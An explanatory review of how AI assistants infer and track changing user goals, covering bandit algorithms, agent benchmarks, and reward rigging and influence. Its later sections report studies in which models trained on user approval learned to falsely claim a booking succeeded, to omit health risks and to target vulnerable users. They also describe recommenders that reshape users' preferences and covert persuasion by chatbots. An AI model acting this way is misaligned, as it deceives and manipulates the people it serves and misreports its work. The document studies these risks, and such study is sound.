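Success is worth 10 and failure 0. A question costs 2 and always gets a correct answer, so asking and then acting yields 8.

| Turns without news | Belief | Acting now | Asking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 8.2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.756 | 7.6 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.705 | 7.0 | 8 |

Asking again is worthwhile from the second turn. If the goal were fixed, the agent's belief would stay at 0.9 and asking again would never be worthwhile. If shoppers announced four out of five changes, their silence would be evidence that the goal had not changed, and the agent could wait until the seventh turn to ask again.

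The chance that users will change their minds also affects when the agent should ask. Even a perfect answer has only a 75.6% chance of still being right three turns later, so the agent should check just before it does something it can't undo.

### Forgetting, detecting and modelling change

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) distinguishes gradual drift from abrupt shifts. A listener's taste in music may drift with the seasons, but it will seem to shift suddenly when someone else uses the same account. An algorithm can give old answers less weight, or try to detect when the change happened and discard everything before it.

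One of their algorithms looks for changes by repeatedly comparing the same pairs of options. For each pair, it stores the latest results and counts one option's wins in the older and newer halves. If the counts differ by more than a set threshold, the algorithm starts learning again from nothing. If it stores 20 results per pair, a user who goes from choosing A over B 80% of the time to 20% will produce about eight wins for A in the older half and two in the newer half, which is unlikely to be chance. But ten options form 45 pairs, so storing 20 results for every pair takes 900 comparisons. A music service can collect that many from clicks, but a shopping agent can't in a dozen turns.

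Another approach is to build the drift into the model of the user. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher, 2016) models the utility function as a Gaussian process that changes a little at every step. If the correlation between one step and the next is 0.95, the correlation over 20 steps is only 0.36, so the model gives little weight to a result from 20 steps ago. Reducing the weight of old data gradually worked better than discarding all the data at regular intervals. Both worked much better than the standard method, which treats old and new data alike.

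Forgetting also stops an algorithm from becoming permanently overconfident. When the model assumes a fixed goal, its uncertainty about a well-tested option keeps shrinking, and the usual proofs require the algorithm to give exploration increasing weight over time. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) shows that a constant weight is enough when the model forgets, because the uncertainty grows again.

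Discarding everything an agent has learned about a user is wasteful if only some of the user's preferences have changed. *PEARL* (2026) presents a method for selective forgetting and tests it on simulated users. About three-quarters of these users gradually reverse their preferences over three rounds of training and then stop changing. Exploring while preferences were changing improved later results. By the tenth round, the method scored 3.6 points higher than one that always chose the option it estimated to be best.

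### When comparisons can reveal a change

When preferences change, researchers use dynamic regret, which compares each choice with the option that was best at that moment. The bounds for tuning an exoskeleton assumed that one option was best throughout. *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) proved the first dynamic regret bounds for pairwise comparisons. With *K* options, *T* rounds and *S* changes, its algorithm's regret grows roughly as √(*SKT*) if *S* is known in advance, and as *S*√(*KT*) if it isn't. Going from one change to nine therefore multiplies the bound by three in the first case and by nine in the second.

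Many changes matter little, though. If a traveller's favourite alternates between two almost equally good hotels, an assistant that always books the same one loses very little. In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) asked whether an algorithm that doesn't know *L*, the number of significant shifts, could achieve a regret of about √(*KLT*). A shift is significant when each option has performed badly over some period since the last significant shift.

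The answer depends on how the user's preferences relate to one another. An option's margin is the amount by which its chance of winning a comparison exceeds one half.

- **Condorcet condition:** at any moment, some option wins at least half the time against each of the others.
- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the options have a ranking, and if A ranks above B and B above C, A's margin over C is at least as large as A's over B and B's over C.
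- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** with the same ranking, A's margin over C is no larger than A's margin over B plus B's margin over C.

Suk and Agarwal proved that no algorithm can achieve the desired rate under either the Condorcet condition or strong stochastic transitivity alone. Their algorithm achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, when strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality both hold.

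Their counterexample needs only three options, such as hotels. On some days the traveller always prefers the first hotel to the third, and on other days the third to the first. The second hotel almost ties with both every day, so it is always a safe choice. If a fair coin decides the type of day, every comparison comes out 50:50 over time, and the assistant learns nothing from the answers. It can't discover that the second hotel is safe, because the answers would look the same if the first hotel were the safe one. Every algorithm loses at least an eighth of a point per round on average in some version of this example, and never improves.

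The example breaks the triangle inequality because the first hotel at times always beats the third, even though each is nearly tied with the second. The logistic choice model rules this out because it satisfies both of the stricter conditions. An assistant that relies on this model can therefore track significant shifts, provided that the user's choices actually follow it.

The counterexample also requires preferences to change about every other round, so it doesn't contradict Saha and Gupta's bounds, which allow more regret for more changes. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) avoids the obstacle by defining the best option by a weighted average of its chances of beating the others, and proves an optimal bound for that definition.

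### Changes that users announce

A customer talking to an agent can say that their goal has changed. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents respond to such changes, using 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel. A simulated customer works through a fixed list of goals and often says so when moving to the next one. For example, a bank customer might prove their identity, look at recent transactions and then dispute a charge.

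On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the shifts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. "Recovered" means only that the agent acknowledged the new goal and didn't transfer the customer to a human. Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o but scored higher on the tasks themselves, 70% to 60%. On the new retail tasks, between 65% and 89% of the agents' tool calls counted as redundant. That measure counts exact repeats and also more than two calls to the same function, some of which may have been necessary.

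These models are from 2024 and 2025. Many of the shifts are easy to handle. A customer who moves from viewing transactions to disputing one has added a goal, and what the agent learned earlier is still true. A revised or withdrawn requirement is harder to handle because the old version is still in the conversation.

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 125 tasks, including programming, database queries and summaries, into dialogues in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. Eight recent models fully solved 58–64% of the tasks when they received all the final requirements in one message, but only 18–26% after the dialogues with the most revisions.

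The length of the dialogues explains little of this. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.78 with a single message, 0.73 in a long dialogue where the user kept confirming that nothing had changed, and 0.47 in an equally long dialogue with revisions.

Summarising the conversation hardly helped, since a summary can preserve both the old requirement and its replacement. Having another model maintain a list of current requirements, and delete outdated ones along with any conclusions based on them, worked better. This raised one model's score from 0.37 to 0.47. Giving it the correct final list raised the score only to 0.55, presumably because the outdated messages were still in its context. In a simulated service for deliveries and travel bookings, the gap disappeared when the user restated the final request. An agent could get a similar benefit by reading the order back to the user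 before placing it.

### Changes that users keep to themselves

Users don't always say so when they change their minds. *HorizonBench* (2026) reports better results when users state a change of preference outright than when they only imply it. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark built around users who change their minds without saying so. These users also misstate their first request and have limited patience. The benchmark's tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online store, and from the retail and airline parts of a customer-service benchmark.

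Each goal is a set of conditions that software can check. One shopper wants black wide-leg jeans with a regular fit and tummy control, in size 3X-Large, for under $20, and any one of 14 possible purchases would satisfy her. Her goal can change in four ways. She may add a condition, drop one, replace black with grey, or want a different product.

A language model writes a flawed version of the request, which might leave out a condition, state a wrong value or rest on a false assumption. That model and a second one must then independently identify the same flaw. Software also checks the wording and carries out both the true request and the flawed one to confirm that the flaw has the intended effect. For example, when "under $20" becomes "options that fit my budget", the number of acceptable purchases rises from 14 to 25. These checks rejected 31% of the candidate requests for web shopping and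 almost half of those for customer service.

The standard user starts with 10 points of patience. A question uses up 2 points and a rejected proposal uses up 4, while searching the shop or looking up an order uses none. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to submit its best answer.

When the user's patience reaches a set level, their goal has a 60% chance of changing. A question can also trigger a change by making the user reconsider. With the standard user, a question on a relevant topic does so 20% of the time. Such a change uses up one of the scheduled opportunities for the goal to change, so asking more questions can't increase the maximum number of changes. The user doesn't announce the new goal, but answers later questions and judges later proposals according to it.

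In one episode, a more suggestible customer asks to exchange a throw pillow, but gives an item number with a digit missing. The agent looks up the order, finds that the item is a desk lamp and asks the customer to check. This question changes the customer's goal, which is now to exchange an espresso machine and a laptop from another order. When the agent asks for confirmation, the customer corrects it. The agent then asks the customer to confirm the new request, and this changes the goal again, to exchanging the lamp after all, but for a different replacement. The agent asks which one and makes the right exchange. Its four questions used up 8 of the customer's 12 points of patience.

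### What asking achieved

The main experiment used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the standard user and one flaw per request. Zhang, Chao and colleagues compared seven published ways of asking questions with three agents of their own. One agent lists the current requirements and checks each proposal against them. Another does the same and also keeps a "playbook" of lessons about which questions were useful in earlier tasks. The table gives average success, with partial credit for nearly correct purchases in web shopping. "After a shift" covers tasks in which a change of goal altered the right answer.

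| Agent | Web shopping | Web shopping, after a shift | Retail | Retail, after a shift | Airline | Airline, after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 53% | 46% | 50% | 33% | 47% | 29% |
| Asks when unsure | 55% | 49% | 68% | 56% | 55% | 41% |
| BED-LLM | 56% | 52% | 70% | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| List and check | 57% | 53% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 39% |
| List, check and playbook | 58% | 53% | 71% | 61% | 59% | 37% |

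Asking users questions helped much more in customer service than in web shopping. BED-LLM, which chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, was the best published method in web shopping and airline service and practically tied for the best in retail. It only slightly outperformed the other published methods, and the researchers' own agents only slightly outperformed it. The playbook agent also learned from one task to the next, which the published methods couldn't do. The airline results varied too much between runs to rank the better methods.

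BED-LLM had the best result of the published methods in web shopping after users changed their minds, even though it discards hypotheses that conflict with earlier answers. This is possibly because many of the changes affect a single condition, so most of the earlier answers remain true. It also used up most of the user's patience, leaving fewer than 2 of the 10 points on average. Only about half of its web shopping score came from tasks where it had learned every hidden requirement, and the rest came from good guesses.

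When users' goals stayed fixed, success in retail rose from 50% to 73% for the agent that never asked, from 68% to 87% for the one that asked when unsure, and from 71% to 86% for the playbook agent. Asking when unsure therefore worked as well as the more elaborate playbook method. In web shopping, the playbook agent's lead over the agent that never asked fell from about five points to one, so asking was useful there mainly because goals could change.

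In 66–74% of the retail failures after the user's goal changed, depending on the agent, the final result would have been right under the previous goal. In web shopping the figure was only 8–10% for the same agents, so most of those failures had other causes, such as choosing a product that didn't meet the old goal either.

The user's manner mattered more than the method of asking. In retail, the playbook agent succeeded 78% of the time with a "dependent" customer, who is patient and volunteers information, and 43% of the time with an "avoidant" one, who often declines to answer. Asking also helped more when requests contained several flaws. When an airline request had four flaws, the agent that never asked succeeded 7% of the time, compared with 52% for the playbook agent.

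The changes of mind are rather artificial because they occur at random. Real shoppers often change their minds for reasons an agent can see, such as a high price or a long delivery time, and an agent might learn to anticipate these changes. The results also depend on how much patience the researchers assumed users lose with each question or rejected proposal. If a question annoyed users as much as a rejected proposal, asking would look less attractive.

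### Evidence from real sessions

To see whether the same problems occur in practice, Zhang, Chao and colleagues analysed 16,596 sessions from ten weeks on an unnamed commercial agent platform, each with at least two messages from the user. They used two language models to check whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request.

The reported misalignment rate of 23.7% is a share of the sessions on which the two judges strictly agreed, not of all 16,596 sessions. The text doesn't give the number of sessions on which they agreed. If the judges disagreed mostly about borderline cases, the rate across all sessions could be quite different. The figure also includes both poorly expressed requests and changes of mind, so it doesn't measure how often users changed their goals.

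The sessions included all four kinds of goal change in the benchmark. Misaligned sessions needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without misalignment.

### A changed goal, a slip or the agent's own mistake

Suppose an agent has recorded that a shopper wants black jeans, and the shopper then asks for grey ones. The shopper may have changed their mind or misspoken, or the agent may have misunderstood them earlier. Assume the agent starts with the probabilities in the first column below, and the shopper's replies state the current goal correctly 90% of the time.

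| Explanation | Before the reply | After one reply of "grey" | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper still wants black and misspoke | 85% | 39% | 7% |
| The shopper changed from black to grey | 10% | 41% | 62% |
| The shopper always wanted grey | 5% | 20% | 31% |

After one reply, the agent is still unsure whether the shopper misspoke, and a second reply nearly settles it. But a changed mind remains exactly twice as likely as a misunderstanding however often the agent repeats the question, because the shopper would now give the same replies in either case.

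The shopper wants grey whether they changed their mind or the agent misunderstood them, so the next purchase is the same. But the cause affects how far the agent can trust everything else it has recorded. If the shopper changed their mind about the colour, their earlier statements about size and price probably still hold, but if the agent misunderstood a message, whatever else it took from that message is doubtful too.

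Older evidence can help the agent tell the explanations apart. Four requests for black followed by four for grey suggest a change, whereas the same eight requests in a mixed order suggest noise. The agent can also reread the original message to check whether the shopper said "black". This is easier if it keeps outdated requirements on record with the evidence that replaced them, as the list-keeping agents in Drift-Bench++ do.

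When a user rejects a proposal, the agent should similarly check it against the recorded requirements. If the proposal broke one, the agent made a mistake. If it met them all, the record is incomplete, wrong or out of date. Both problems can occur together. In another Drift-Bench++ episode, an agent's question led a shopper to add a requirement for quality materials without saying so. The shopper then rejected the agent's next proposal, only because the agent had pressed the "buy" button on a page where no product was selected. An agent that inferred from this rejection that the shopper's goal had changed would have been correct, although the change did not cause the rejection.

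Robots that work alongside people can look for signs of a changed goal in what a person does. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a person who seemed to be making a salad picks up chocolate, and the robot has to consider whether they are now making something else. Early steps are often ambiguous because different dishes share them. Once the robot detects a change, it chooses helpful actions that also encourage the person to act in ways that reveal the new goal.

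A shopping agent can instead ask directly, "You said black earlier. Have you changed your mind, or did I misunderstand?" Drift-Bench++ scores only whether an agent ends up doing what the user wants, not whether it identifies the reason for a contradiction, so its results don't show how often such a question would be worth trying the user's patience.

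## Assistants that can influence the goal they are learning

In Drift-Bench++, an agent's question could change a shopper's goal, but the agent could not control what the new goal would be, so it had nothing to gain from the change. Other assistants might be able to steer users towards goals that are easier to meet. Suppose a travel assistant is scored on how well a trip matches what the user says they want, and night flights are the easiest to find. If it asks, "You'd be happy with a night flight, wouldn't you?", many people will agree, and the assistant can then book one and get full marks.

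An assistant with a correct belief about a fixed goal can't expect to gain this way. Averaged over the answers it might hear, Bayes' rule gives back the belief it started with:

$$\mathbb{E}_a[b_a(\theta)]=b(\theta)$$

A leading question makes "yes" more likely whatever the user wants, so a "yes" is weaker evidence of the user's goal. This gives the assistant less reason to ask leading questions, unless it treats the answer itself as the goal or the question changes what the user wants.

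### Rigging the answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its main example, a child choosing a career asks one parent and adopts the answer as the goal. The banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1, because the example assumes a banker's rewards are easier to get. The child is scored by whichever function it ends up with.

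A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change which reward function it expects to learn, on average. It is unriggable if that average is the same whatever the agent does. An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, which is that facts outside the agent's control determine the goal and its actions only reveal them. If *h* is everything the agent has done and seen, and μ is a possible environment, the process must have the form

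$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h)$$

The agent's experience can change only the probabilities of the environments, and each environment has its own fixed probabilities for the goals.

| What the child knows | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
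| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other says | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second row, the parents may disagree, in which case the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks. The child can't exploit this without knowing what each parent would say.

Some agents can still exploit an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. Each function still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

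Riggable processes can lead to a stranger result, in which the agent makes a choice that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point under either reward function:

| Choice | Value under the banker function | Value under the doctor function | Function the child learns | Child's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

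Asking the father scores one point more under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because her answer leads to the more generous function. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the agent accept such a loss.

### Asking what the user would have said

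Their remedy is to define the goal by a counterfactual. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own function and put it in the envelope. If they tell it to maximise the function they would have put there if they had never switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. More generally, the designers choose a default policy, and the correct goal is whatever the agent would have learned by following that policy.

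Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal, which the scores below use.

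| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent | Score | Counterfactual agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

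In the second row, the ordinary agent already knows that both parents would say "doctor", but until it hears the answer it gives each function half the weight, so the money seems to be worth 5. Asking would reduce that value to 0, so it doesn't ask. A sound assistant never expects to lose by hearing a free answer, but this agent does, because the answer would change how it scores outcomes.

These tests favoured the counterfactual agent because its own default policy defined the correct goal. They illustrate the reasoning behind the remedy but do not show that it would work with people.

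The remedy also requires a lot of knowledge. Somebody has to choose the default policy, and here that choice gave the mother's opinion authority over the father's. The agent has to predict what people would have said in a situation that never occurred. Designers may also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a lot in advance. That is difficult for an assistant meant to help people who can't specify their goals beforehand.

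### When the user's goal is part of what changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider assistants that can change the user's goal itself. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds a set of "cognitive states" θ to the ordinary model. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges outcomes, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each has its own reward function. An action *a* can change both the state of the world *s* and the state of the person, with probability

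$$T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$$

In one example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to being shown a conspiracy theory. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. If the system then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

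Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system makes five choices. Its best policy depends on which version of Bob judges them:

| Who judges | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Leave him alone |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Show them |
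| Every Bob there could be, each with a veto | Allowed | Forbidden | Leave him alone |

Judging by Bob's current goal rewards the system for making him easier to please if the later gains exceed the initial loss. If the system makes only two choices, leaving him alone scores 20 and changing him scores 0, but with three choices the scores are 30 and 100. Judging by his final goal ignores any earlier objections, so the system would show him a conspiracy theory even if it made only one choice, because he would approve afterwards.

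A short planning horizon therefore helps in some cases and does harm in others. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may predict that clickbait will make users lose trust in its recommendations.

Judging an assistant by the user's initial goal gives it no reward for changing that goal, but causes other problems. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant keeps him one, and if he recovers, it converts him again. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write poetry, and keeps pushing him to write it after the life of a poet has made him hate it.

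Derek's case also shows a limit of the counterfactual remedy. The assistant can't alter the fact of his original ambition, so learning it is uninfluenceable, yet the assistant still changes Derek. One objective that Carroll and colleagues compared resembles the remedy because it uses the goals a person would have had without the assistant. An assistant pursuing that objective would also push Derek into poetry, and it would not try to help people develop better goals than they would have reached alone.

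The veto in the last row is their own proposal. A policy π is acceptable only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

The assistant picks from the acceptable policies one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every version would welcome, but when the versions disagree strongly, doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either led to undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

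They worked with known reward functions, so the difficulty isn't just a lack of data. But the totals for the current goal rely on a point meaning the same to both versions of Bob, and philosophers dispute that it does.

### Manipulation learned from thumbs-up

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training language models from feedback is closest to judging by the final goal, because people rate a response after it has affected them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether models trained on users' approval learn to manipulate those users. They repeatedly trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

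In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and far more users went ahead. The second setting closely resembles Bob's case, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic.

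The model also learned which users to manipulate. Suppose 2% of users approve only when a chatbot encourages their bad habits, and the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice gets approval from 98% of users, but one that can tell the groups apart can get approval from all of them by giving each group the response it prefers. In a simulated therapy setting where 2% of users were in the first group, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and treated the others properly. It did this even when users' profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

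Countermeasures worked only partly. Mixing in safety data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying to subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which don't check how a model treats the few users it has learned to exploit.

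The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments show that a model can learn to find such users during training if they exist, but they don't measure how common such users are. The experiments also covered only short conversations. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether a model would learn to change someone's goals gradually.

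Newer work has focused on sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces it to flaws in human feedback that favour agreement over correctness. It measures this "reward tilt" across several models and datasets, and finds that the tilt predicts which way training changes a model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering. Feedback may not be the only cause, since earlier research cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, although that result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models.

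A sycophantic assistant wins approval by following the user's opinions, whereas Bob's recommender wins it by changing them. Sycophancy therefore shows that training can favour approval over the truth, but it is weak evidence about whether assistants learn to change people's goals. Flattery may still affect those goals indirectly, by keeping someone attached to a plan they would have abandoned after honest advice.

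### Eight weeks of covert argument

An incentive to change people matters less if assistants aren't very good at it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for the policy, and the margin of error on the percentage-point estimate includes zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

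The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to make its argument. It raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the argument. But people whose conversations offered more openings heard the argument more often and were no more persuaded. Users were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

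These results suggest that casual remarks in unrelated conversations have little influence on people's opinions. An assistant that is learning someone's goal has more opportunity to influence it, because the conversation is about that goal. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert campaign, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

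In both experiments, the researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions. Unlike the models of Williams and colleagues, the chatbot didn't learn from feedback which arguments worked on which people, so one trained that way might be more persuasive. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence so far that the strong effects researchers measure in studies occur in everyday life.

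### Influence that people want

An assistant that was forbidden to influence its users at all would be much less useful. Part of a tutor's or therapist's job is to change how people think, and designers form their goals as they work. Even the night-flight question, asked neutrally, might lead a traveller to consider for the first time whether they mind arriving tired, and the answer would still be their own even if it was new.

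Carroll and colleagues use a second example to show how hard it is to separate this from manipulation. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but the rewards and transitions are identical in the two examples, so no rule that uses only those numbers can do both. Giving every version of Diana a veto would block the nudge, because she doesn't want it beforehand.

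Whether an assistant's influence on its user's goals is acceptable may depend on how it changes them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. An assistant could apply this distinction without deciding what its user ought to want.

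Asking users afterwards whether they approve is a poor substitute. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. People who heard the case for a conspiracy theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against, and reported more trust in AI, so judging by approval would have favoured the misleading conversations.

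Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the effect of that promotion. Requiring accuracy is therefore useful, but an assistant can still mislead by saying only true things and leaving out important facts, as the model that advised on smoking did.

### Do assistance games remove the incentive to deceive?

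Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as a way to resolve RLHF's "incentives for deceptive behavior". In principle, this is correct in the booking example, because the assistant's reward would depend on whether the user had a ticket, so it would gain nothing from a comforting lie. But the training software must be able to calculate that reward. The Minecraft software could look up the true blueprint, whereas a company training on real users may have only their ratings, which bring back the incentive to please.

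Even an assistant that shares the user's goal exactly may have reasons to hide things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study actions that give the user less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the reward. They found three reasons for an assistant to choose such an action:

- **To pass on what it knows.** An assistant that can't send messages might hide a hotel's listing to signal that something is wrong with the hotel.
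- **To learn what the user wants.** If the user simply picks whatever looks best, hiding the prices could reveal which style of hotel they prefer.
- **To prevent mistakes.** Some users choose worse when they have more information.

The last of these follows from the logistic choice model. Suppose hotel A is better than hotel B by 7 points if its pool is open and by 1 point if the pool is closed, and both are equally likely. With β = 1, a user who knows the pool is closed picks the wrong hotel 27% of the time, and one who knows it is open almost never does, so the average error rate is 13%. A user who doesn't know chooses based on the average advantage of 4 points and errs only 2% of the time. The assistant therefore gets a better result by not telling the user whether the pool is open.

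Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than deception because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. A user who doesn't know it may be misled. They prove that the assistant has no incentive to hide information to learn the user's preferences if the user plays optimally or can tell the assistant those preferences. They also prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference when the assistant's policy is judged as a whole, though the user and assistant may have to communicate in an unnatural code.

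These results all assume that the user's goal stays the same. If the goal can change, the designers of an assistance game have to decide which version of it the two players share. If they choose the user's current goal at each step, an assistant that plans at least three steps ahead still does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.
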